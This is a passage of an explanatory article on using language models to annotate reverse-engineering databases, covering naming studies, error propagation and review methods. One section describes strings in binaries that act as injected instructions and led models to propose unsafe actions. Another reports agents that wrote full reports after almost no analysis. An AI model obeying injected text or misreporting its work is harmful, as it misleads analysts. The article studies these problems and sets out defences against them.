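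The correlation fits this idea, but it has other possible explanations. More careful or more interested analysts may both write more notes and understand more. Understanding may also come first, since people mostly name the functions they have already worked out. Counts of handwritten and model-written names also measure different things. An analyst who types ten variable names makes ten decisions, while ten names from the model may take a single click, so the number of model-written names is a poor measure of how much thought went into the work.

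An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling who does the naming. Two groups of analysts would read the same correct summaries of ten functions. One group would type its own names, and the other would receive those names. Both would then answer questions about the program with the database closed. No published study of reverse engineering appears to have done this, but several have tested parts of the idea.

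In *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension*, Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy (2025) asked 56 participants questions about source code. One group saw labels that named the algorithms and gave some information about them. That group's median score was 6 points (about 23%) higher, and it took no longer. So names can help people understand code even when someone else chose them. However, these labels named known algorithms, and such a name can remind programmers of what they have already learned, while a label such as `handle_request` gives them much less to recall.

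Results for machine-written variable names are less encouraging. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 people with some reverse-engineering experience four decompiled functions and asked two questions about each. For each function, they randomly showed participants either IDA's plain pseudocode or a version with names and types from DIRTY, a model trained to supply them. The added names and types made no significant difference to correctness or speed, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its margin of error runs from 40% lower odds of a correct answer to 45% higher.

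One function in the study shows how a plausible name can do harm. It goes through a tree and calls another function on every node, and participants had to say which argument was the function to call. DIRTY had named one argument `cmp`, with a type that suggested a comparison function, and another `e`. But the code contained this line:

```c
ret = (e)(cmp, t);
```

The program calls `e`, so `e` is the function and `cmp` is only data passed to it. Almost everyone who saw the plain pseudocode answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's names got it wrong. When Yang and colleagues asked people how they had reached their answers, they found that those who were right had looked at how the code used each argument, while those who were wrong had relied on the names and types.

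### Evidence from note-taking

The part of the hypothesis about writing things yourself has had better tests in schools and universities. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues had pupils aged 14 and 15 in England study two texts. All the pupils studied one text with a language model they could question. For the other text, one group took notes without a model and the other took notes with one. The pupils took a test three days later, and the final analysis included 344 of them.

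| Test and maximum score | Group 1: model only | Group 1: own notes | Group 2: model only | Group 2: model and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Questions about facts (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils who took notes without the model did better on every test. Taking notes while using the model helped less, and didn't help with free recall. One reason may be that about a quarter of the pupils who did both copied the model's text into their notes, according to Schools Week's *Note taking is still king but can AI help kids understand context*. An analyst who pastes a model's summary into a comment is doing much the same thing.

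*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a sequence closer to the one that worked in the EURECOM study. Thirty students at the University of Michigan watched three short lectures, each with a different kind of help. In one, a model wrote structured notes roughly every two minutes. In another, it summarised what the lecturer had just said, and the students made their own notes from the summaries. In the third, they had only a transcript. Test scores were highest when students worked from the summaries and lowest when the model wrote the notes.

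The finished notes also arrived later than the summaries, so the difference may be partly due to timing rather than who wrote them. Remembering a lecture is a different task from working out what a program does, where the text stays on the screen and the hard part is inference.

All this makes the hypothesis plausible without proving it. An analyst can act on it by reading the model's summary, finding the lines that support the summary and then typing the name, even if it is the name the model would have chosen. This takes minutes for a few important functions, but it isn't practical for 2,000 and is hardly necessary for a recognised library routine.

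### People like the help more than it helps them

In two of these experiments, people preferred the kind of help that benefited them less. Chen's students liked the automatic notes best, and most of the pupils in England preferred the model to note-taking and thought it more useful. In a third experiment, Yang's participants preferred DIRTY's variable names to IDA's placeholders, although the names made no measurable difference. Participants who answered wrongly also tended to rate DIRTY's suggested types as more helpful than those who answered correctly did.

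The EURECOM survey has a similar gap. Of the 48 participants, 44 agreed that the model helped them understand functions faster, and 34 felt more confident in their solution with it. Half of the participants were experts, and their understanding rate barely changed. One expert admitted to going faster, taking less care and missing important details as a result.

An analyst's impression that a model is helping isn't good evidence that it is. A better check is for the analyst to close the summary and explain from the code alone what input the function takes, what it changes and what uses its result. An analyst who can't do this has accepted the annotation without understanding the function. That may be fine, as long as nobody later assumes that the analyst understood it.

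People who often used models for reverse engineering were more cautious. They sent an average of 20 queries per program, compared with 35 for people who used them less often, but they didn't understand the programs any better. Sending fewer queries isn't enough if people believe the answers they get.

### Agents that match the best people

In the EURECOM study, a person did the analysis with a model as an assistant. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine newer models working alone. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier study, so they could compare the agents directly with its participants. Each model ran five times on each program, using IDA through a version of ida-pro-mcp with 61 tools and no debugger. The table shows average scores, which are out of 7 because this study left out the extra point for a full solution.

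| | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| **Top ten people** | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| **Middle 28 people** | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| **Bottom ten people** | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

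Statistical tests rule out that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 trailed the top ten people by more than one point on either program. The models took about 11 minutes per program. The people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets, so the models were about seven times faster on RPC and four times faster on Secrets.

It is odd that the top ten, who had the highest understanding rates, took 75 minutes on RPC when the average for all participants in the original study was about 68. The agents would still be more than six times faster than that average.

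Both programs are small and unobfuscated, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues can't rule out that a model had seen it. Even so, the accuracy figures from the GPT-4o generation are clearly out of date. A current model's names are probably right more often, which gives the analyst even less reason to read the code.

### No names left behind

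The best agents never renamed a function, changed a type or wrote a comment, though they had tools for all three. The prompt described the task without suggesting a method, and only the final report was scored, not edits to the database.

The way the agents moved through the programs also explains why they could manage without notes. On RPC, people had already seen the function about 86% of the times they opened one, compared with 8% for the agents. A name is useful to someone who keeps returning to a function or meeting it in other code. The agents jumped around the program, read nearly every function they opened only once, and kept the text in their context windows. Both groups saw about the same share of the program.

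This works only if the program fits in the model's context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real programs and found that the pseudocode exceeded a million-token window for 1.9% of the programs that come with Linux and 39.1% of Windows applications. For programs this large, an agent has to keep its findings outside the context window, and the analysis database is an obvious place.

Another of their experiments suggests how much reading good annotations might save. They changed the decompile tool to return the original source code, with all its names and types. The three best models then read 65% of the functions in RPC instead of 89%, and 33% in Secrets instead of 73%, and scored about the same. Source code has a clearer structure as well as better names, so annotations alone would probably save less. But an agent that reads fewer functions also has fewer chances to notice a wrong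 name.

In the weakest runs, by contrast, the agents wrote plenty of text but did almost no analysis. Of the 90 runs, 17 scored zero. In 12 of those, the agent made at most two tool calls that could have revealed anything about the program, but still wrote a full report. All 12 used models with downloadable weights, the kind analysts use when they can't send code to an outside company.

### The next person to open the database

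Suppose an agent spends 11 minutes on Secrets and writes a correct report. A month later, a colleague opens the database to check whether a new version has the same weakness. Every function still has its `sub_` name. The colleague can learn from the report that the program derives its encryption keys badly, but still has to find the code that does it. If the report is lost, nothing in the database shows that anyone has analysed the program.

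The simplest remedy is to make annotation part of the task. The prompt can require the agent to rename the functions it has read before it finishes, comment on the ones that matter and give an address for each claim in its report. A line in the report might then read (the addresses are invented):

> The key depends on only two bytes of the password (`derive_key`, 0x402310). `show_file` (0x4027c0) doesn't block `../` in file names.

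Addresses also make it easy to catch a report that describes functions the agent never read. The bridge's log lists every function the agent decompiled. If the report describes nine functions and the log lists only two of them, the other seven descriptions are guesses. A script can make this comparison in seconds, but it won't find mistakes about functions the agent did read. Finding those requires the tests for names and comments.

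A team may have a well-annotated database and still have nobody who understands the program. When a person has written the names, a colleague can usually ask why a function is called `derive_key` and learn which other explanations the analyst ruled out. A new session with the same model has no memory of the session that chose the name. It can read the function again and give a reason, but that reason is a new interpretation. To keep the original reasons, the team has to save the transcript of the first session along with the database.

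If a team will work on a program for months, one person should therefore read the central functions after the agent has finished, check its comments against the code and name those functions by hand. The provenance record should list what that person checked. Otherwise the next reader can't tell whether someone thought about a name or merely left it in place.

### Readers of feature labels

No comparable study seems to exist for neural networks. Researchers have measured whether a label predicts a feature's activations, and in the MAIA evaluation people used labels to pick out matching photos. Those tests evaluate the labels, but none measures whether people understand the network better when they read machine-written labels or when they write their own.

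The closest evidence comes from a small pilot in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes freely exploring the paper's feature viewer, SAEfarer. There was no comparison group. The viewer had no written labels, so the students had to work out each feature's meaning themselves.

The students generally liked the tool but found it hard to check their conclusions. The viewer showed only a few words around each activation peak, and several students asked to see the whole article. When someone copied a snippet into the box for testing text, the activations didn't always match the original ones, because words outside the snippet had influenced the originals.

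If naming helps people understand, the effect should be at least as strong for features, which have no callers or instructions to fill in what a label leaves out. A feature viewer could test this fairly easily by hiding the machine-written label until the reader has typed a guess and tried it on a few sentences. The viewer would need to let readers edit the whole article, or a correct guess might look wrong.

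## How wrong annotations spread, and which to review first

A wrong annotation does harm beyond the part it describes, because people and models use it as evidence when they annotate other parts. Reviewers don't have time to check every name in a large program, so they need to know which mistakes spread furthest and do the most harm.

### How one wrong name becomes three

Suppose a model names the byte-adding function `sub_401a20` `verify_signature`, then works upwards through the functions that depend on it. (`sub_403f00` is a new invented function that calls `sub_401b10`.)

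| Function | What the model reads | Name it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| `sub_401a20` | A loop that adds up bytes | `verify_signature` |
| `sub_401b10` | Stops if the result of `verify_signature` doesn't match | `accept_signed_message` |
| `sub_403f00` | Runs a command if `accept_signed_message` succeeds | `run_trusted_command` |

A reader would conclude that the program accepts commands only from authenticated senders, when anyone who can compute a byte sum can send it one. The last function doesn't call `sub_401a20`, so its pseudocode doesn't show the original mistake. If an analyst later corrects `verify_signature` to `checksum8`, the new name appears in the callers at once. But `accept_signed_message` and `run_trusted_command` remain unchanged, because the disassembler doesn't record why the model chose those names.

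TTPDetect, the malware-analysis agent in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, names functions in this order, so a wrong name goes into the prompts for the function's callers. Later, when the agent needs context for a suspicious function, it fetches neighbours whose names sound relevant. In the paper's example, it skips `MapFileToReadOnlyMemory`, whose name sounds like a generic utility. If that name were wrong, the agent would probably never open the function and discover the error.

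A correct name can also mislead if it is imprecise. Another function in the example, `unhookModuleExports`, removes hooks that security software has placed in system libraries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified this as disabling defences, but it also listed four attack techniques that the function doesn't use. The paper attributes one of these, stealing credentials through hooks, to reading too much into the name. The full agent reads the surrounding code before it decides, and its precision on labelled functions was 93%. An analysis can therefore still be accurate despite imperfect names if a later step checks the code.

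### The arithmetic of five names

If a function calls five others, and each of their names independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten called functions, it falls to about 35%.

The damage depends on how often a wrong name below leads to a wrong name above. Suppose that the model misnames 10% of callers when all five names are right and 40% when at least one is wrong:

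```
share of callers misnamed = 0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 40% = 22%
```

If the functions above these also call five functions each, the share of wrong names rises to 31% at the next level and 35% at the one after that. The 40% is an assumption, and no published study seems to have measured how errors build up through a whole program. But the bottom of the program is a good place to spend review time, because in this calculation, reducing the share of wrong names there from 10% to 2% would lower the share one level up from 22% to 13%.

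### Why wrong names come in groups

Real errors are correlated. One model usually writes all the names, so it is likely to make the same mistake in every similar function. It also reads its own earlier names, and some tools are designed to make names consistent with each other. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) describes one such tool, GenNm. For one variable, GenNm chose `packet` over `message`, `buffer` and `buff` because it was closest in meaning to the names of connected variables, including `ip_hdr`. This is usually sensible, but if `ip_hdr` were wrong, `packet` would probably be wrong too, and their agreement would make both seem correct.

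Models also tend to describe the standard version of a familiar algorithm, even when the code differs from it. *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026) made small changes to programs and had GPT-4 summarise them. When the line `j += 1` was removed from a merge sort, the summary still included that step. A program with five slightly altered textbook algorithms could get five wrong descriptions for the same reason.

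If each of five names is right 90% of the time, the chance that all five are right ranges from 50%, when no two errors ever coincide, to 90%, when they always do. Grouped errors therefore affect fewer callers, but they are much harder to notice. All five names would be wrong once in 100,000 cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. If five neighbouring names all mention signatures, they may all come from a single guess.

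### Experiments with misleading names

Several experiments have measured how false names affect a model's reading of code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, renamed functions and variables without changing what the code did. In one task, they took the misleading names from an unrelated function, then asked a model to choose between the correct description and the description of that unrelated function.

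*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used a harder task, predicting the exact output of 20 short functions, and compared small models with students from an earlier experiment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in both studies.

| Reader | Task | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Description | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |
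| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | Description | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Description | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Output | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Output | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Beginners | Output | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Experienced students | Output | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Most of these models lost little or nothing when the names were meaningless, but all of them lost at least ten percentage points when the names were misleading. This supports keeping a placeholder instead of guessing a name. Good names still have value, because when Shen and colleagues had models write their own summaries, meaningless names also lowered the scores, though misleading names lowered them further.

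The experienced students did best when the names were misleading, perhaps because they ignored the names and traced the code. But they were a subgroup of 50 undergraduates, so this result may be due to chance.

These models are old or small, and a name borrowed from an unrelated function is more wrong than most of a model's own guesses. The result of a control experiment by Shen and colleagues may hold up better. They asked models for a variable's type when the nearby code settled the answer, and misleading names made no significant difference compared with the originals. A wrong name should therefore do most harm when the evidence against it is outside the nearby code. This is usually true of a called function, because the caller's pseudocode shows the function's name but not its body.

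### False reassurance

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested notes instead of names and included newer models. They had models look for vulnerabilities in 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one, using notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false, either describing a safety check that wasn't there (a false assurance) or reporting that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). In both cases the model had the code and could have checked the note against it.

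Liu and Gao found that models detected real vulnerabilities up to 19 percentage points less often when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. People don't always do this, and three participants in the EURECOM study reported a buffer overflow that a model had invented. By the same reasoning, names like `check_bounds` and `verify_signature` deserve more suspicion than `unsafe_copy`, since they give the next reader a reason to stop looking.

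Warning the model in the prompt wasn't a reliable fix. The best wording presented assurances as claims to verify and raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain didn't hold up on new functions. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the model which notes had failed worked better. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and by about half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been chance.

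The evidence on comments is mixed. Liu and Gao cite a 100-sample test by Thornton in which deliberately misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models.

### Text that comes from the binary

Some misleading text is already in the program, such as strings written to look like instructions to the model. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) measured the effect of such text using harmless test programs. When the text was mixed in with the rest of their input, the models proposed an unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases, compared with none of 40 for clean versions of the programs. Presenting the text clearly as data reduced the number of unsafe proposals to 15. A separate check outside the model then blocked all 15 and still allowed all 40 of the analyst's legitimate requests.

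Because of this risk, the safest way to start on an untrusted binary is to give the model read-only tools and hold its proposed names in a queue until someone reviews them. If the model needs to edit directly, the bridge should enforce a short list of allowed actions, such as renaming and commenting, because the model may not obey a rule in the prompt. Any text that the model copies from the binary into a comment should be in quotation marks, with a note that it came from the program. Otherwise the next model may mistake it for the analyst's own words.

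The same text can also look like several pieces of evidence, such as when a string appears in a list of strings, the pseudocode and an earlier comment. In a second experiment, Santos-Grueiro combined the output of three analysis tools. A rule that counted each tool's record separately accepted a false claim in all 32 draft reports. When the rule grouped records by where in the program they came from, it accepted none of the false claims and kept all 32 true ones. A reviewer can do the same by checking where each piece of evidence came from.

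### When later analyses reuse a feature label

A function's name appears in its callers automatically, while a feature's label spreads only when someone uses it in another analysis. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* trains simple classifiers, called probes, on sparse autoencoder features to predict whether an AI agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. It then uses the features' labels to explain what the probes respond to. For GPT-OSS 20B, one feature labeled "legal and formal language" is among the top five for both probes, so an error in that label would distort both explanations.

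The warnings wouldn't change, because the probes use activations and not labels, so the mistake is harder to catch. Removing the ten most important features reversed four of ten decisions by the GPT-OSS tool-need probe, which is evidence that the features matter to the probe but not that their labels are right. The paper rightly treats Neuronpedia's descriptions "only as a cross-check rather than as ground truth" and compares its own labels with the passages that activate each feature most.

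Reused labels can also distort research results. The mislabelled "previous token" head in Pythia-160M became part of an answer key for an interpretability agent. A disassembler can list every place that uses a function, but no comparable tool lists every analysis that uses a label. Anyone who reuses a label should record its source and version, so that if the label is later corrected, people can find and update the analyses that depend on it.

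### Ranking names for review

A reviewer can rank annotations by multiplying three rough estimates:

```
priority = chance of error × (1 + number of dependents) × cost of a mistake
```

Dependents include a function's callers and any annotation whose provenance record lists the name as evidence. For a feature label, they are the explanations and monitors that use it. Adding 1 keeps functions without callers in the ranking. The cost can be a score from 1 to 10, and names that promise safety belong near the top of that range. With invented numbers, four names might rank like this:

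| Name | Chance of error | Dependents | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `verify_signature` | 20% | 12 | 10 | 26.0 |
| `copy_bytes` | 5% | 180 | 1 | 9.1 |
| `decode_config` | 50% | 1 | 3 | 3.0 |
| `format_date` | 10% | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

`decode_config` is the least certain name, but it comes third in the review order because little depends on it. `copy_bytes` is probably right but is worth a quick check because it appears in so many functions.

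The chance of error is the hardest of the three to estimate. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) offers some guidance from tests of three language models on obfuscated Java code from 51 projects. Longer functions were harder to name, and scrambled control flow did more harm than encrypted strings. At best, the models recovered 16% of all names exactly, but 33% of field names. Giving the model the rest of the class generally helped, though more context wasn't always better. Decompiled Java keeps more of its structure than machine code does, so these patterns are a better guide to binaries than the percentages.

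Errors can also come from the tools that produce the model's input. *SoK* warns that models inherit the mistakes of disassemblers and decompilers, such as wrong function boundaries. If the tool has split one function into two, the names given to both parts are more likely to be wrong.

### Sampling the rest

Suppose 2,000 names remain after the reviewer has checked the highest-ranked ones. The reviewer can roughly estimate how many of these are wrong by checking a random sample. The sample has to be random because choosing names that look suspicious would make the estimate too high, and choosing names that are easy to check would probably make it too low.

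If the reviewer checks 100 names and finds 12 wrong, the best estimate is 12%, or 240 of the 2,000. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval, where *p* is the share found wrong, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96:

```
( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 100, the interval is about 7% to 20%, or 140 to 400 wrong names. Correcting the 12 found in the sample leaves nearly all of the wrong names in place. Checking 400 names and finding 48 wrong would narrow the interval to between 9% and 16%, about half as wide for four times the work. A sample with no errors wouldn't prove that all the names are right. If 3% of them were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time.

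Sampling within groups gives the reviewer more to act on. Here the reviewer has checked one name in 20 from each of three groups (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Names | Checked | Wrong | Estimated total wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | 1,200 | 60 | 2 | 40 | 1–11% |
| Long functions | 600 | 30 | 6 | 120 | 10–37% |
| Obfuscated functions | 200 | 10 | 4 | 80 | 17–69% |

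The total is still 12 wrong out of 100, but the obfuscated functions make up a tenth of the names and a third of the estimated errors. The intervals for single groups are wide, so a reviewer may want to check extra names in a doubtful group. The reviewer then has to weight each group by its size when calculating the overall estimate, or the extra errors will inflate that estimate.

### Accepting, correcting, rejecting and rolling back

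The reviewer should accept a name only after checking the evidence for everything it implies about the function, even if the name sounds plausible. For important names, the reviewer should run the function as well as read it.

If part of a name is wrong and the code shows what is right, the reviewer should correct it and then check its dependents. In the opening example, changing `verify_signature` to `checksum8` should send `accept_signed_message` and `run_trusted_command` back to "not reviewed". The model can then rename them from the bottom up, but it should do so in a new conversation because the old one still contains the wrong name.

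If the evidence doesn't support the name and nothing better is available, the reviewer should reject it, restore the placeholder and record the reason. Anything that depended on the rejected name needs the same treatment as the dependents of a corrected name.

Rolling back, or undoing a whole group of edits, makes sense when the group has too many errors to fix one at a time. If a wrong name does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, a group is worth keeping only if fewer than 20% of its names are wrong. By that rule, the short functions in the table can keep their names, and the obfuscated ones should go back to placeholders, except for names the reviewer has confirmed. The long functions are right at the limit, so they need a larger sample.

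A run also needs to be rolled back if the run itself went wrong, for instance if the model followed instructions in the binary's text or a bug applied names to the wrong functions. The error rate in a sample is then irrelevant, because the mistakes may be deliberate or concentrated in one place.

Restoring a copy of the database from before the model's run is the quickest way to roll back, but it deletes everything people have added since. It is better to reverse the model's edits from the log and skip any name a person has changed or confirmed. If there is no log, the analyst should export the human-written names before restoring the copy.

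### Review by a second model

A second model can check 2,000 names in less time than a person needs for 100, but the published evidence on its judgement is only moderately good. *DecompileBench* (2025) compared a model's verdicts on decompiled code with people's, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.91 for how the code wrote constants, but only 0.66 for incorrect names and 0.53 for meaningless ones. The model tended to mark names as incorrect over small differences in meaning, and it missed some that were meaningless. This kind of review depends on judging whether names mislead, though current models may be better at that.

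Shared errors are the bigger problem. A second model has probably learned the same textbook algorithms as the first, so it may also mistake a merge sort with a line removed for a normal one. Suppose 200 of 2,000 names are wrong, and the second model flags 80% of the wrong names and 10% of the correct ones. The table compares this with a case where both models make the same mistake on half of the wrong names, so the second flags none of that half.

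| | No shared errors | Half of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Correct names flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong names missed | 40 | 120 |
| Share wrong among unflagged names | 2.4% | 6.9% |

In both cases the flagged names are a good place for a person to look, because between 31% and 47% of them are wrong, compared with 10% overall. But if the two models share errors, the lack of a flag from the second model is much weaker evidence that a name is correct. The reviewer can estimate how much weaker by checking a random sample of the unflagged names.

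Using a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap but won't remove it. It also helps to hide the first model's work from the second, by showing it the function under its placeholder name, without the first model's comments and with placeholders for any called functions that nobody has reviewed. The second model can then propose its own name, and a person can check the cases where the two names differ in meaning.

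Giving the same model another attempt is a poor substitute for a second opinion, since extra effort fixed few of the failed runs in tests by Benkraouda and colleagues. Testing the original machine code is a better check, because the result doesn't depend on a model's prediction of what the code does.
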